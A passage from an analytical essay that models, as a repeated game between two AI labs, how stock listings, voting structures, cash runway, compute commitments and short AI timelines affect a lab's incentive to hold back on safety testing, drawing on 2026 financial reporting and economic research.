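| 20% (three times the money in six years) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 47% (ten times the money in six years) | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Every figure is above 0.5, the threshold in the basic game. The required return alone would push δ below 0.5 only if owners demanded more than 100% a year with a one-year response, or about 59% with an eighteen-month response. No ordinary investor expects that on average. The return matters only where the threshold is high. If a short lead is so valuable that δ* is 0.9, a lab facing a one-year delay can hold back at a required return of 8.4%, but at 11.5% its δ falls just below the threshold.

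### Does a listing make managers short-sighted?

Critics of the stock market usually complain about its focus on quarterly results more than about the returns investors require. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives and interviewed others. They received 267 replies to 3,174 emailed surveys and another 134 on paper at a conference in New York. Of the executives surveyed, 78% said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

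Executives cared most about matching earnings from the same quarter of the previous year and the analysts' consensus forecast. They wanted to hit these targets to support the share price and their own careers and reputations, more than to earn bonuses. Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* quotes Rajgopal as saying that chief financial officers disliked the system but had to "play the game or risk losing their jobs".

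The survey supports the idea that managers will give up later value for a visible result now, even when they believe the company would be better off waiting. But only about a tenth of the executives approached responded, and respondents may have repeated what they learned in business school. They also described the sacrifices as small or moderate, and the survey does not convert them into a discount rate.

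It is harder to establish whether listed companies behave differently. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares listed American companies with similar private ones, assuming that private companies with few owners face less pressure for quick results. Its data on private companies cover about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, the working-paper version found that private companies invested nearly 10% of their assets each year, compared with 4% for listed ones, and responded 3.4 times as strongly to changes in their investment opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. Short-termism would produce this pattern, and a general difference between the two groups is less able to explain it.

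Companies choose whether to list, so matching listed and private companies by observable traits such as size can't remove every difference between them. Private companies might also invest too much, in which case the listed ones are being prudent. The study's comparison also fits frontier labs poorly, because a lab before its listing looks little like the private companies in the study. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised money from outsiders, each time at a new price, so a listing would change less for them than for a family business.

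Listed AI companies do not seem short of investment either. Alphabet and Meta, for example, have spent enormous sums on data centres. If their shareholders are impatient, it is to win the AI race, and they reward spending that speeds it up. A lab can invest heavily in the future and still do too little testing.

### Three companies and the stock market in 2026

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $85 billion. Its shares jumped, then dropped to $118.24 by 23 July, about 12% below the listing price of $135, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*.

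The SpaceX listing put pressure on OpenAI, which had filed confidentially for its own in June. On 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune that this would be an "ill-advised moment" with everything happening in safety. He also said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The listing might come in 2027 or later (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

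If Altman meant what he said about safety, he was agreeing with the theory that public shareholders shorten a lab's horizon. But Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that 2027 had been the likely date for months and that the explanations had changed. In June, Altman was reportedly delaying the listing until OpenAI could get a $1 trillion valuation. Before that, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. Safety may be a real reason without having decided the date. OpenAI also still depends on investors while it is private, because it has to persuade them to fund its next round.

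Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its public listing and began trading on 19 November 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company is likely to ask investors for patience during its first years as a public company while it spends billions.

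Investors were watching the company's growth from the first morning. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and Dina reported that this slowdown was the main question for some investors. Analysts had already set price targets averaging about $116. The executives in Graham and colleagues' survey worked hard to meet benchmarks of this kind.

The listing also affected what Anthropic told investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the share-sale filing by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the company was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company might word a filing that way on its lawyers' advice and then act as carefully as before. But the wording suggests that Anthropic expected public investors to see safety spending as a drawback.

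Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Employees of private labs can sometimes sell before a listing. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. Owners who sell before a careless release comes to light avoid the loss it causes, so requiring staff to hold shares for longer than the response delay would encourage restraint. But early sales also make people rich enough to resign, or to object without fearing for their income.

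### Who holds the votes

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot force the company to hurry, because its founders and a trust hold the power to choose directors (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

| Class of share | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
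| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Delaware law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of those it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios thought that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they do, Anthropic will pay more for new capital in exchange for being able to disregard its investors' wishes.

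The founders' votes don't depend on how many shares they own. Each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together the seven own roughly 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do, they will control half the general votes while entitled to about 2% of the profits. They still have a reason to care about the share price, since a higher price means larger gifts.

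Founders have controlled Alphabet and Meta for years through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's.

Investors seem to tolerate such arrangements. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock. Figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter show that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on control, so this doesn't prove that founder control improves a company.

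These votes weaken the claim that outside money makes labs impatient, at least at labs whose founders hold them. Investors can affect the price of the next share sale and the wealth of staff, but they can't dismiss the people in charge, so the founders' own view of the future matters more. Zuckerberg, for example, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be a smaller risk than being too slow to reach superintelligence. Few outside investors would have urged him to risk that much money to move faster.

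A founder who accepts a low return may still act impatiently if they expect a decisive breakthrough soon, after which today's conduct will not matter. Suppose a founder requires only 5% a year but expects such a breakthrough at a rate of 0.5 a year. With a response delay of eighteen months, the founder's δ is 0.44. A venture investor who requires 20% a year but expects a breakthrough at a rate of 0.05 a year has a δ of 0.71. In the basic game the investor would hold back and the founder would not. If this founder cared only about profit, protecting them from investors would make the lab less careful. Founders who care about safety for its own sake could use the same protection to accept losses that investors would refuse.

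Anthropic's trust is supposed to check the founders, but Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, if most of them cannot agree on a vote, its votes are cast the way the public voted. After the share disappears, the trustees, who do not profit from the company and so require no return, would have the most power.

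## Cash burn, runway and the pull of financial distress

Founders with enough votes can ignore their investors only as long as the company can pay for computing power. A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and if it cannot, it loses the future profits that made restraint worthwhile. Runway is how long a company can operate on its cash at its current rate of spending. A short runway can make a patient owner act impatiently, because the company may not last long enough to benefit from a good reputation. Limited liability strengthens this effect, because shareholders can lose their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts.

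### Debt and limited liability

Maksimovic (1988), in *Capital Structure in Repeated Oligopolies*, showed that tacit collusion breaks down when firms borrow beyond a certain limit.

The two-lab game shows why. Suppose one lab owes a fixed payment D every period, and its owners can walk away and leave the company to its lenders. If D is 1 or less, the threshold stays at 0.5, because the lab could still pay its lenders during an all-out race. If D is between 1 and 3, the lab can't cover the payment once the race begins. Its owners then give up the company and get nothing more, so cutting corners earns them 5 − D once. Holding back earns them 3 − D in every period. Restraint is at least as good when

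(3 − D) / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 − D,

which gives

δ ≥ 2 / (5 − D).

| Fixed payment per period (D) | Threshold δ* |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

With D = 2, an all-out race would cost the owners 1 unit per period if they had to keep paying. Limited liability lets them stop, so the lenders bear that part of the punishment. Restraint also becomes less attractive because the lenders take two thirds of what it earns.

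A contract for computing power has the same effect as debt if the lab must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Labs have borrowed fairly little from banks, but some have signed very large contracts of this kind.

Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, applied similar reasoning to customers who can't judge quality before they buy. A firm that secretly lowers quality saves money now and loses business later, so in effect it borrows from its customers. A healthy firm has no reason to do this, because a bank loan would cost it less than the damage to its reputation. A firm close to collapse may be unable to borrow any other way. Customers who understand this will be wary of buying from a firm in financial trouble, which weakens its finances further.

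### Turning a runway into a hazard

Suppose a lab's cash lasts L years, after which it must raise more, and that each attempt fails with probability q. If it faces the same risk every time its money runs low, the average yearly hazard is

h = −ln(1 − q) / L.

With an eighteen-month runway and a one-in-four chance of failure, h = 0.288 / 1.5 = 0.19. The table shows the effective discount factor for several cases, assuming a required return of 0.15, a one-year response delay, no growth and no other hazards.

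| Runway | q = 10% | q = 25% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Eighteen months | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Three years | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Only a lab that lives from one small funding round to the next, or one that investors are about to abandon, has a discount factor below the basic threshold of 0.5. If δ* is 0.75, though, a one-in-four risk is enough to keep a lab with eighteen months of cash from holding back, but not a lab with three years of cash.

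The formula spreads the risk evenly over time, but real risk is concentrated around funding rounds. A lab might have to raise money just once, at the end of the current period, with probability q of failing, and be safe after that. With δ = 0.8 and the usual payoffs, holding back is then worth 3 + 12(1 − q) and cutting corners 5 + 4(1 − q). At q = 0.3, holding back is worth 11.4 and cutting corners 7.8. The lab holds back unless it thinks failure is more than 75% likely, because a company that will probably survive still has most of its future to protect.

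This assumes that investors treat the careful and the careless lab alike. If an early release instead impressed them enough to make the money certain, cutting corners would be worth 9 whatever q is, and the lab would prefer it once q passed 50%. It would gain the usual short-term profit and also a better chance of surviving. But the need for money could also make a lab more careful, because a careless lab would be less likely to get the money if investors learned of a skipped test before they paid. So the effect of an approaching funding round depends on whether investors see the new model before they see its faults.

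### What the labs earn, spend and owe

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 and amended in November. The company is legally liable for false statements in the prospectus, though the third-quarter accounts are unaudited. OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, so its figures come from journalists who saw documents prepared for investors or spoke to people who knew the contents.

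| | OpenAI (press reports) | Anthropic (filings and announcements) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion, adjusted | Loss of $0.6 billion; adjusted profit margin of 15% |
| Cash flow | Forecast of −$278 billion for 2026 to 2030 | +$6.6 billion from operations, January to September 2026 |
| Latest fundraising | Up to $20 billion sought, incomplete on 1 December | $117.6 billion in November, before fees |
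| Spending on compute | $856 billion planned by the end of 2030 | $900.9 billion committed, running to 2045 |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half from the second quarter to the third. Its adjusted loss, $10.1 billion in the second quarter, also grew, but the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. An operating loss also differs from cash burn, because paying staff in shares uses no cash and a data centre can use a great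 deal of cash before it appears as an expense.

The best evidence on cash burn is a presentation that OpenAI gave investors in July, which the Financial Times obtained. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and its spending to exceed its revenue by a total of $278 billion. On that forecast, the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 runs out in 2028, according to IT之家's *AI太烧钱* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' story. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*).

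OpenAI's earlier forecasts turned out to be too optimistic. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives three of them by year. In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in $14 billion more cash than it spent over 2026 to 2030. By autumn 2025 it expected to burn $69 billion over the same period, and by early 2026, $179 billion. The July figure is higher still, although Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes it as an improvement. Either OpenAI made an even higher forecast between early 2026 and July, or the definitions differ.

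OpenAI began 2026 with about $40 billion. The $122 billion raised in March brings the total to $162 billion, which leaves about $116 billion to find by 2030. The gap may be larger, because some of the March money was not certain to arrive. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile for investors, reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment was conditional.

In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it lowered the target to no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By 1 December it had not completed the smaller round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If OpenAI's cash burn were as large as its adjusted loss, $20 billion would last less than six months.

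That falls well short of a failed refinancing. The lower valuation is still nearly 50% above the $852 billion that investors agreed to in March, and OpenAI forecasts that its money will last at least another year. Its position resembles the middle row of the runway table. Nobody outside the company knows q, but even at 25% the risk would reduce OpenAI's patience about as much as adding 19 percentage points to its required return.

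Anthropic is in a much stronger position. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while it spent $482 million on buildings and equipment. Its reported loss for the same period was about $80 billion, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the recorded liability for those notes grew as the company's value rose.

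In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its operations still generated $6.6 billion in cash from January through September, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing.

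Anthropic then held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported that its listing and private share sale in November added $117.6 billion. Together, the cash, investments and share proceeds come to about $250 billion, before subtracting fees and spending since September.

Against this, Anthropic's October prospectus lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which the company cannot cancel, according to Tully. The amendment of 10 November put all its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The total excludes a further $150 to $175 billion of expected payments, according to EconoTimes'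 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business as of June.

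By a rough calculation, if Anthropic spent all of its $250 billion on the payments due by the end of 2030, it would still need about $48 billion a year from customers to cover the rest. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. It could therefore meet these commitments even if its revenue stopped growing, provided its other costs, including any computing power not yet under contract, stayed below about $20 billion a year. But it would then enter 2031 with no reserves and about $450 billion still to pay.

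Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have no runway of their own, because their parent companies pay for them, mostly out of advertising profits. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) cites HSBC's remark that Meta had recently borrowed heavily for AI, while most big cloud companies used their own cash flow. SpaceX funds xAI from its other businesses, including sales of computing power to xAI's rival Anthropic, and from its share sale in June.

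These three labs face almost no risk of running out of cash, though a parent company can still shrink or close a lab that disappoints it.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have often studied airlines to see how financial weakness affects quality, because outsiders can measure airline safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents and profits at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and near-accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. The link held even though government inspectors supervised all of the airlines. But major accidents are rare, which makes any such link hard to establish, and Golbe (1986), in *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry*, had found no clear relationship.

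Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied more common failures, lost luggage and late flights. Airlines' service got worse when they were in financial distress but improved once they entered bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a company stop most payments to its lenders while it reorganises, so a bankrupt airline has less need to raise cash quickly and, if it expects to survive, a reputation to rebuild. If bad managers caused both the losses and the lost luggage, the improvement would be hard to explain, because many managers stay on through a bankruptcy.

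*Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) found that product shortages rose by roughly a tenth after supermarket companies took on heavy debt. It measured shortages using records from US government staff, who note missing products when they visit shops to collect prices for inflation figures. Keeping less stock frees cash to pay lenders now, but empty shelves eventually drive customers away.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that American companies with more debt, or a greater likelihood of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls tended to be more serious. A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault and the company or a regulator acts on it. If indebted companies are also slower to admit faults, the study understates the effect of debt on product failures.

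Financial distress can also make firms less restrained in competing with rivals. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, examined 14 major American airlines from 1985 to 1992 and found that those in worse financial condition were more likely to start a price war. Weaker airlines had less reason to wait for the long-run benefit of high fares.

Anthropic and OpenAI are already competing on price. OpenAI, which loses far more money than Anthropic, has cut prices aggressively, according to Dina, who cites Bloomberg. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to lower prices and discounts between the second and third quarters. This fits Busse's pattern, but a healthy company trying to win customers would also cut prices.

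These studies support the direction of the predicted effect better than its size. Most measure small lapses by companies with ordinary debts. Nobody has yet run a similar comparison for AI labs, and there are too few labs to do so. One case also points the other way. OpenAI scrapped a release over safety in late September, the same month it was asking investors for $30 billion, when a lab desperate to impress them would have been tempted to release the model.

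### Losses that a lab chooses

A lab loses money largely because it is training the next model, whereas an airline in distress loses money because its passengers don't pay enough to cover flights it has already scheduled. The Decoder reported that in early 2026 OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training during the year and expected to burn $25 billion, so without the training it would have had cash left over. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion to serve its customers, according to Kahn.

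By this argument, a lab with large losses is being patient, because it gives up profits now for larger ones later. Its owners could stop the losses whenever they wanted and still have a business. This is a good reason not to treat a $10.9 billion quarterly loss as a sign of distress in itself.

But a lab can't easily choose to stop training. Its model would soon be outdated, and its customers can leave at short notice. It would survive as a company but drop out of the game in which its reputation for care was valuable. Much of its computing power is also under contract, so it would still have to pay for that after cancelling a training run. If investors change their minds, losses the lab chose to take on can quickly turn into distress, just when it may have the least control over its spending.

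Unlike an unexpected shortfall, a planned loss gives a lab time to raise money. A lab that knows it will need money in 2028 can start raising it in 2026, as OpenAI has done, and accept a lower share price instead of risking failure. This makes q smaller than the large gap in its forecast suggests.

### Rescue by backers

A large lab might also survive a failed funding round because others would lose too much if it collapsed. In November 2025 HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030. Lichtenberg noted that its main suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, stood to gain or lose with it. Microsoft and Amazon are also shareholders. A supplier with a half-built data centre and no other tenant might accept shares instead of cash.

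If rescue is likely, the hazard from running out of money is much lower than the chance of a failed funding round. But an unconditional rescue also weakens the punishment for cutting corners. If backers in the two-lab game guarantee the lab at least 2 per period in an all-out race, instead of 1, the threshold δ* rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 0.67. For a lab with an eighteen-month runway and q = 25%, a certain rescue raises δ from 0.71 to 0.86. The lab becomes more patient, but the threshold rises by slightly more.

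A rescuer would also set conditions. A cloud company that takes on part of a lab's losses would want customers to use its data centres, so it might press for faster releases. A more cautious backer could require testing. Either way, the rescue would change who makes decisions, so the lab's own patience would matter less.

A rescue is not certain either. HSBC thought borrowing was possibly the hardest way for OpenAI to fill the gap, because Oracle and Meta had already made lenders nervous by borrowing so much for AI. The suppliers have other customers, and many have also invested in Anthropic. If one lab failed, they might gain more by moving its capacity to another than by rescuing it.

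### Contracts that run for years

Anthropic has signed contracts that run to 2045, which suggests that its managers expect to be in business for a long time. The contracts also suggest how its leaders think AI will develop, though a lab can sign a long contract mainly to get a lower price. According to Rijo, Anthropic's prospectus described short-term computing power as costing "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year commitments.

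The same contracts make a shortfall more dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained this in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel asked why a company that expected extremely powerful AI within a few years was not buying far more computing power. Amodei replied that labs must order data centres one or two years before they know how much revenue they will have. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If the company assumed that this would continue and bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year for 2027, he said, even $800 billion in revenue would leave it bankrupt. Being wrong about the growth by a single year would be enough to cause this, and nothing could hedge the risk.

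Amodei also suggested that some other companies had not worked through these risks. He was talking about competitors, so this is weak evidence about how they plan, but his description of the problem matches Maksimovic's model. Computing contracts set D, and if a lab buys for the best case, D may exceed what it would earn in a bad year. Its owners would then have little to lose from a reckless release. Buying for a poor case leaves them with more to lose, but the lab risks having to turn customers away.

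EconoTimes summarised Amodei as saying at a New York Times conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a case it expects to beat nine times in ten. A company that took the risk of ruin seriously would plan this way. Amodei acknowledged that customers might go to competitors if capacity ran short. Anthropic did run short in the third quarter and rented expensive capacity at short notice.

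Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has kept to that plan. Its commitments for the twelve months after September total $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That is far less than a trillion dollars, but it leaves no margin unless sales grow or the company uses its reserves. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these commitments. A lab in that position can't easily accept a long delay to a release that its sales depend on, however much its founders care about the next decade.

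Anthropic can afford a delay because of its reserves. It has about $250 billion, so it could pay a year of these commitments with no revenue and have around $180 billion left for its other costs. It could hold back for several months even if its rivals did not, long enough to see whether they would follow. OpenAI has less room to delay. It needs new money by 2028 on its July forecast, even if its revenue grows almost tenfold by 2030, and a long pause would bring that date forward.

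## Short timelines and the expected end of the game

A lab with enough cash for many years may still act impatiently if its leaders expect the competition to end in two years. Timelines are beliefs about when AI will match or exceed people at most work. Several lab leaders expect this within a few years. If they are right, and if what the labs did beforehand no longer matters once such AI arrives, the labs are close to the last period of their game.

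### How restraint unravels

Two labs that know which period is the last will cut corners in it. Neither then has a reason to show restraint in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. This happens however many periods there are, and even if the labs value future payoffs as much as present ones (δ = 1), because neither can expect restraint now to lead to cooperation later.

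The argument depends on the last period having only one equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) showed that cooperation can survive a fixed end if the one-period game has several equilibria and the players prefer some to others. Suppose that in the last period each lab earns 8 if both hold back, but a lab that cuts corners while the other holds back earns only 6, because governments shut out any lab that launches its most powerful system carelessly. The other payoffs stay as they were. Both labs holding back is now an equilibrium of the last period, and both cutting corners still is too. The labs can threaten to play the bad equilibrium if anybody cheats earlier, which would lower the cheat's last-period payoff by 7. If δ is at least 0.5, that threat is enough to support restraint in every period.

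### When nobody knows which period is last

An uncertain end lowers δ without causing the unravelling, but only if the labs can never be sure that the game will be over by a particular date. Suppose both labs are sure that it will end by 2030 but don't know exactly when. If it lasts until 2030, they will know they are in the last period and will cut corners. They can foresee this, so restraint unravels from 2030 back to the present, however unlikely the game was to last that long.

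A steadily rising risk that the game will end has the same effect. If the labs expect that risk to climb until δ falls permanently below δ*, they know that restraint will fail from then on, so it fails now too.

A temporary drop in δ does less damage to cooperation than a lasting one. Suppose δ falls to 0.3 for one period and then returns to 0.8. After the bad period, joint restraint is worth 10 units more than an all-out race, and at δ = 0.3 those 10 units are worth 3 today. Cheating gains 2 units, so the labs still hold back.

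The unravelling also requires common knowledge of the end date, meaning each lab knows the date, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Lab leaders publicly disagree by several years about when transformative AI will arrive, so they are far from having common knowledge of a last period.

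### Doubt about the rival

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) keeps the game's fixed end but changes what the players know about each other. One player thinks there is a small chance, q, that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A rational player who can choose other strategies then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because a single unprovoked breach would reveal that they are not bound to it, and cooperation would start to unravel. The number of rounds in which anyone cheats therefore has an upper limit that depends on q, not on the length of the game. In the equilibria that are best for the players, all the cheating happens near the end.

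With the payoffs of the labs' game, the proof rules out cheating in those equilibria while more than 3 + 8/q periods remain. At q = 10% that is 83 periods. If each period is a year, the proof rules out nothing in a game that the labs expect to last five years. If rivals respond within a month, so that each period is a month, it rules out cheating until about the last seven years. But the bound is loose. At q = 100% it gives 11 periods, although a lab that was certain its rival played tit-for-tat would cheat only in the last period.

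In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers joint restraint to cheating alone, as a lab that cared about safety for its own sake would. Cooperation can again last until the final few periods, though it doesn't have to. For this to happen, each lab must be unsure of the other's preferences. If everyone knows that one lab cares only about profit, both cut corners from the start.

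In either model, a lab that cares only about profit behaves well until late in the game, so a rival's good record is weak evidence of what it will do at the end. Its promises are weak evidence too. For example, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause in AI development if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). A lab that sincerely plays tit-for-tat would take that position, but so would a lab that only wanted to look cooperative.

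### Experiments with a known end

Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. Participants played ten-round games. Cooperation in the first round rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while cooperation in the tenth round fell from 14% to zero.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect earlier in a game with practice. To settle the question, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed the earlier data and ran a new experiment. Students at New York University played games of four or eight rounds and knew the number in advance. They played up to 30 games, changing partners after each. Each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected.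 If only one defected, the defector earned 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, and 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

The table shows how often the students cooperated in games 16 to 30. The second column gives the chance of meeting a cooperative partner at which starting out cooperatively does as well as always defecting.

| Game | Chance needed | First round | Last round | All rounds |
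|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% | 33.2% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% | 55.2% |

In theory, every figure in the last three columns should be zero. Cooperation did collapse in the last round, but cooperation in the first round depended heavily on the payoffs and the length of the game. The two games with the same figure in the second column had similar rates of first-round cooperation, even though one was twice as long. Embrey and colleagues concluded that a longer game increases cooperation mainly by making it worth more, not because people find it harder to reason back through more rounds.

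Cooperation unravelled slowly. In the easy eight-round game, the most common point for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. The researchers fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% in the easy eight-round game, but it soon fell below 10% in the other three.

Without discounting, each of the two labs must think the chance that its rival will hold back is at least 1 / (H − 1), where H is the number of periods left. If the labs expect three more years and take a year to respond to each other, H is 3 and the minimum chance is 50%. If they respond within three months, H is 12 and the minimum is about 9%.

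The labs will reach the end of the game only once, so they won't learn to defect earlier by playing repeatedly. If they behave like the students, they will cooperate for a while and then defect as the expected end approaches, when their systems will be most powerful. But students playing for between $12 and $35 are an imperfect guide to companies, and labs employ people to think several moves ahead.

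### Turning a forecast into a hazard

Because nobody knows the date, it makes more sense to treat a short timeline as a hazard than as a known last period. If a leader gives probability p to advanced AI within t years, and the yearly rate is constant, that rate is

h = −ln(1 − p) / t.

If the median forecast is m years, p is one half and h = ln 2 / m. A median of two years gives a hazard of 0.693 / 2 ≈ 0.35 a year, as in the earlier worked example. The table's figures are for a required return of 0.15, no growth, and an arrival that ends the game completely.

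| Median forecast | h | δ, one-year delay | δ, eighteen-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 20 years | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

In the basic game, where δ* is 0.5, restraint fails when the median timeline is shorter than about fifteen months if rivals take a year to respond, or about twenty-seven months if they take eighteen months.

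Actual beliefs rarely fit a constant rate. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" at about 90% within ten years, and offered one to three years as a hunch with roughly even odds. Even odds after two years imply a rate of 0.35 for those two years. To reach 90% after ten years, the rate over the other eight has to average only 0.20. Someone might believe this if they thought present methods would either work soon or run into trouble. Including the lower later rate raises δ for an eighteen-month delay from 0.47 to 0.54, which is enough for restraint in the basic game.

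A leader could also believe the opposite, that present systems can't get there but the data centres opening in 2028 will make it possible. The hazard would then be low now and high later. If it stayed high, restraint would unravel back to the present, even if the median date were later than Amodei's.

### What the leaders forecast

| Person | Date | Forecast | Constant rate it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
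| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade | 0.14 |
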